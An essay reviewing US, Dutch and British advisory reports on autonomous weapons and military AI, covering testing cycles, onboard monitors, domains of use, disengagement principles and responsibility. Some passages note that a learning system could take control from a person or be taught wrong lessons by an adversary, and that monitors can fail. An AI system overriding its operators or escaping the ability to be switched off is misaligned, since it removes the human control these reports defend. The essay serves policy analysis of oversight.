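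C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, quoted the strategist Peter Singer as expecting the armed forces to accept autonomous systems first where civilians were unlikely to be hurt, as in anti-submarine warfare, or where targets were easy to recognise. For example, a missile battery's radar signal is much easier to identify than an armed group's truck. Singer had briefed the study group, so his comment isn't entirely independent, but the setting mattered more to him than a general level of autonomy.

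### A minefield that moves

The study proposed a three-year, $60 million experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal" underwater vehicles. A large uncrewed submarine would carry smaller armed ones to a shipping channel. The smaller vehicles would identify enemy ships by their sounds and radio signals, move to intercept them, and ideally fill any gaps in the minefield. The test vehicles would carry dummy explosives.

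People would choose the area and could send a message to activate the weapons. The large submarine might relay some instructions afterwards. But communication underwater is difficult, and a secret minefield has to keep its messages to a minimum, so nobody could count on stopping a mistaken attack. Oversight would depend mostly on the choice of channel and the quality of the database of ships' signatures. That might be acceptable in a strait closed to civilian traffic, but the same weapons would be far more dangerous in a channel used by ferries with engines like those of a naval supply ship.

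The Defense Science Board correctly reported that the Pentagon's weapons directive didn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but required a more rigorous review of them. It is less clear whether the directive would cover the vehicles in the board's study, because the study described them both as torpedoes and as intelligent mines, and the directive doesn't apply to mines.

The study's summary of the directive also seems to contain a mistake. It says that supervised weapons allow a person to intervene "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". In the directive, that exception applies to the senior review, and an operator must still be able to stop the weapon. A reader relying on the summary would think the Pentagon had given up human intervention in cases where it required supervision.

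### Testing after delivery

The Pentagon traditionally tests a system during development, tests it again in realistic operations, and then issues it to troops. The Defense Science Board thought this was inadequate for software that learns, because its behaviour changes and there may be no single correct answer to test against. It recommended a cycle that would continue for the system's whole life:

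1. Run thousands of realistic cases in a simulator.
2. Test the most extreme cases in the real world, and check that the simulator predicted the results.
3. Change the system, then test it again.
4. Release it in stages and keep evaluating it as it learns.

Throughout the cycle, a "red team" would act as the enemy and look for weaknesses. The study suggested starting with logistics software, because experts can easily judge whether a delivery plan is good.

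Suppose the landing software completes 3,000 independent simulated approaches without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The navy could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, but only for that version of the software and in the conditions simulated. If the software then learned from a month of calm seas, the navy would need to test it again.

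The study cited an Israeli company that used simulation in this way, and commercial developers who release software in stages. These examples show that the methods are practical, but not that they are enough for a weapon facing an enemy who adapts. The study also reported that some Pentagon programmes stopped updating their simulation models when the design changed, which would make later results misleading.

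### Monitoring in operation

Because testing can't cover every situation, the Defense Science Board also wanted systems to check themselves while they work. A robot could first test each command in an onboard simulator and reject any whose predicted result broke a rule. A second processor could record the system's inputs and decisions for investigators, like the black box on an airliner. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system already had an extra processor that let operators see the effect of a new function before they relied on it.

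A monitor on the landing drone might predict that a wing would come too close to the hangar, and stop the landing. But it wouldn't protect a sailor whom the sensors had missed, and it might block a risky landing that the operator had good reason to order. The study noted that designers might let a machine take control from a person who gives it contradictory instructions, and that an enemy could stage events to teach a learning system the wrong lessons. A monitor therefore needs its own testing and protection, and a rule about who can overrule it.

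It is hard to tell how much of this advice the Pentagon adopted. The 2023 weapons directive requires a plan for monitoring changes in how and where people use a weapon, which resembles the study's advice, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. The study's definition of autonomy was still in use three years later, when another advisory board included it in a glossary.

### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

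CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) describes the Defense Innovation Board as a committee of technology executives, scholars and technologists. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the board to propose ethical principles for AI. It spent 15 months on the work, consulted more than 100 experts, held two public sessions and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

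The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* recommended that the Pentagon's use of AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles cover office software as well as weapons, and the board stressed that AI isn't the same as autonomy. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and an AI system that recommends officers for promotion may have no power to act.

Two of the principles bear most directly on where a system works and how people can stop it:

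- **Reliable:** a system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the Pentagon should test it within that domain throughout its life.
- **Governable:** a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic safeguards should be able to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

The Defense Innovation Board recommended that the Pentagon sort its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, adopt mature technology quickly where the risk is low, and apply more scrutiny elsewhere. It didn't set oversight by level of autonomy. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* adds that a system may need little or no assurance if no one's life, well-being or property is at stake. The same image-recognition program could therefore need little checking if it sorts old photographs but a great deal if it picks targets.

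### Domains of use and operational design domains

The board's glossary doesn't define "domain of use", but the supporting document suggests its meaning. Developers should state their assumptions about the operating environment, the sensors, the data and the algorithm. For risky uses, the system should detect when it has left its domain, then ask an operator for guidance or halt. This is similar to a car's operational design domain (ODD), with important differences.

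| | ODD of a driving feature | Domain of use of a military AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Conditions such as road type, weather and speed | Apparently the task as well as the conditions |
| How to describe it | Published schemes such as ISO 34503 | The board offers no list of categories |
| Testing | SAE's definition doesn't require any | The board wants testing within the domain for the system's whole life |
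| What happens at the edge | A Level 3 feature asks the user to take over, and a Level 4 feature brings the car to a safe stop | The system asks an operator or halts, depending on its design |
| Who can change the conditions | Mainly nature and other road users | An enemy as well |

A car that stops on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one that keeps driving outside its ODD. Halting is less useful for a drone over enemy territory and impossible for a missile. Turning back may also be unsafe, as with the drone that leaves its convoy when an enemy jams its radio. Designers therefore have to decide what the system should do outside its ODD, and the safest action may depend on the mission.

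The Defense Innovation Board admitted that defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult" for some machine-learning systems, including those that keep learning. Engineers can list the weather and terrain in which they tested such a system, but may not know which small change in its data will make it fail.

### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020 but replaced "domain of use" with "explicit, well-defined uses". This change could matter. Suppose, for example, that a program for distinguishing army lorries from civilian ones gets 2% of pictures wrong in the desert but 18% wrong in snow. If testers use 900 desert pictures and 100 snowy ones, they will find 18 mistakes in each group, or 3.6% overall. An official could then report that the program works well for its defined use, identifying lorries. If its stated domain were "desert, in daylight",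 a commander would know not to rely on it in northern Norway.

A careful programme office could include the conditions when it describes a use, so the new wording doesn't necessarily weaken the principle. But it makes the conditions easier to leave out, as people often do when they quote an SAE level without the operational design domain.

The adopted principle on switching off systems refers to "unintended behavior", but omits the board's explicit mention of escalation and its specification of "human or automated" disengagement. The board also wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The version in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* omits outcomes but adds that personnel must exercise "care". According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan,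 who led the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the differences to lawyers. The 2023 weapons directive requires AI in weapons to follow the adopted principles, which gives them more force than an advisory report.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

The Defense Innovation Board considered whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against an absolute rule because the armed forces already use weapons they can't turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could put them at a disadvantage. Eliahu Niewood of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, had made a similar comparison in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles* (2019). Niewood told the board that many weapons already choose their own aimpoint or home in on a target within set constraints. For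 example, some air-to-air missiles find their target only after launch.

This argument is convincing when applied to weapons that act quickly in a small area. It is weaker for a munition that circles a city for hours, because the situation has much more time to change and the ability to call off an attack matters more.

The board also worried that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than political leaders could calm a crisis. It compared possible safeguards to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a set threshold. A military version might limit how much force a system can use, separate cyber systems from one another, or require extra authorisation for certain operations. These safeguards would limit what a system can do, but a person would not have to approve every action.

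### Commanders, teams and a partial ban

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as an advisory body. Its *Final Report* (2021) concluded that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. The human can authorise a weapon's deployment without authorising each shot. The commission opposed a worldwide ban, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

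It did recommend a firm rule for nuclear weapons, urging the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise their use. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use them, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control such decisions. These commitments apply to one function, the decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever the level of autonomy or the setting.

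*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report commissioned by the Air Force Research Laboratory, examined how well people can supervise AI. Mica Endsley, who has defended levels of automation, chaired the committee. The committee expected AI to need human oversight for the foreseeable future and called for research on displays, training, trust and situation awareness. It treated the level of automation as one design choice among several. The report set out a research agenda rather than a weapons policy, but it is relevant to every policy that relies on a human supervisor.

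*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which two Dutch advisory councils on international affairs and international law wrote at their government's request, went further than the American boards. It recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones, but supported investment in the technology. In 2022 the Netherlands and several other European countries proposed a similar combination of bans and rules at the UN talks. Unlike the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment, the Dutch approach sets a minimum, although governments still have to agree on which weapons are fully autonomous.

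In Britain, *Proceed with Caution* (2023), by a House of Lords committee, urged the government to ensure human control throughout the life of an autonomous weapon. The *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), led by three outside reviewers, by contrast pressed the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous systems much faster. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

### Approval, responsibility and speed

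None of the American reports requires a person to approve every attack. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that humans can't be in the loop all the time because of the scale of interactions, the time and the cost. The commission on AI relied on a commander's authorisation, and the Defense Science Board accepted supervision. Their shared weakness is that a person can authorise or supervise an attack with very little information. The Dutch councils' proposed ban would at least rule out weapons with no meaningful human control, but it wouldn't specify how much information a commander needs.

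The reports are less clear about who is responsible for a system used outside its tested conditions. The Defense Innovation Board gave the fullest account, which divides responsibility into three stages. Before a conflict, the people who specify, buy and test the system are responsible for it. During the conflict, commanders and operators are responsible for their choices, provided they have enough information and training. Afterwards, the armed forces can punish violations, and the state is responsible for acts that break international law.

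Suppose the lorry-recognition program, which testers approved only for the desert, causes an attack on a civilian lorry in snow. If the commander knew about the limit and ignored it, the commander bears much of the responsibility. If the programme office never stated the limit, the commander didn't make an informed choice, and more of the responsibility falls on the people who approved the program. If a supplier changed the software after testing, investigators would need to know who accepted the change. The board's principle of traceability would help because it calls for records of the data, the design and each use. But the board had no rule for dividing responsibility when several people make mistakes. It also warned that some contractors may take more risks when the government protects them against claims from people harmed by their products.

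The Defense Science Board argued that good oversight helps adoption, because commanders won't use systems they don't trust. This is plausible over several years, but within a single programme oversight can easily conflict with speed. The board's study proposed making the time from concept to first fielding the "primary performance metric". If the Pentagon judges managers mainly by that measure, a manager who waits three months to test in snow will look worse than one who tests only in the desert. The Defense Innovation Board's plan to sort uses by risk was a better answer.

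### Critics and conflicts of interest

The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that the Pentagon's call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is open to many interpretations. The Defense Innovation Board had already defended the word "appropriate" by citing the American delegation's argument at the UN talks that the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. The board's proposed classification of risks would have been a natural place for separate rules for different uses.

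C4ISRNET mentions an open letter in which other critics, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Defense Science Board feared that such warnings could turn the public against non-lethal systems as well. It recommended that every autonomous programme have a communications plan and explain its safety measures. More openness would help outsiders judge a system, but it wouldn't address the objection that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

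Some of the boards' members also had ties to companies that could profit from their advice. The 2016 study group had nearly 60 members, including people from Lockheed, Boeing, L-3, IBM, Google and Amazon, alongside academics, retired officers and staff of non-profit laboratories. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) identifies him as executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though he had left that post by then. AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) reports that the Pentagon adopted the principles partly to persuade technology companies to work with it.

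These ties don't show that the advice was wrong. The Defense Innovation Board held public sessions, and its warning about protecting contractors from claims did not favour industry. But the reports' agreement that the Pentagon should adopt AI or autonomy faster is less impressive than it looks, because it partly repeats the views of the same people. Schmidt also chaired the commission on AI, and Murphy and Shields, who led the Defense Science Board's 2012 study, were members of its 2016 group.
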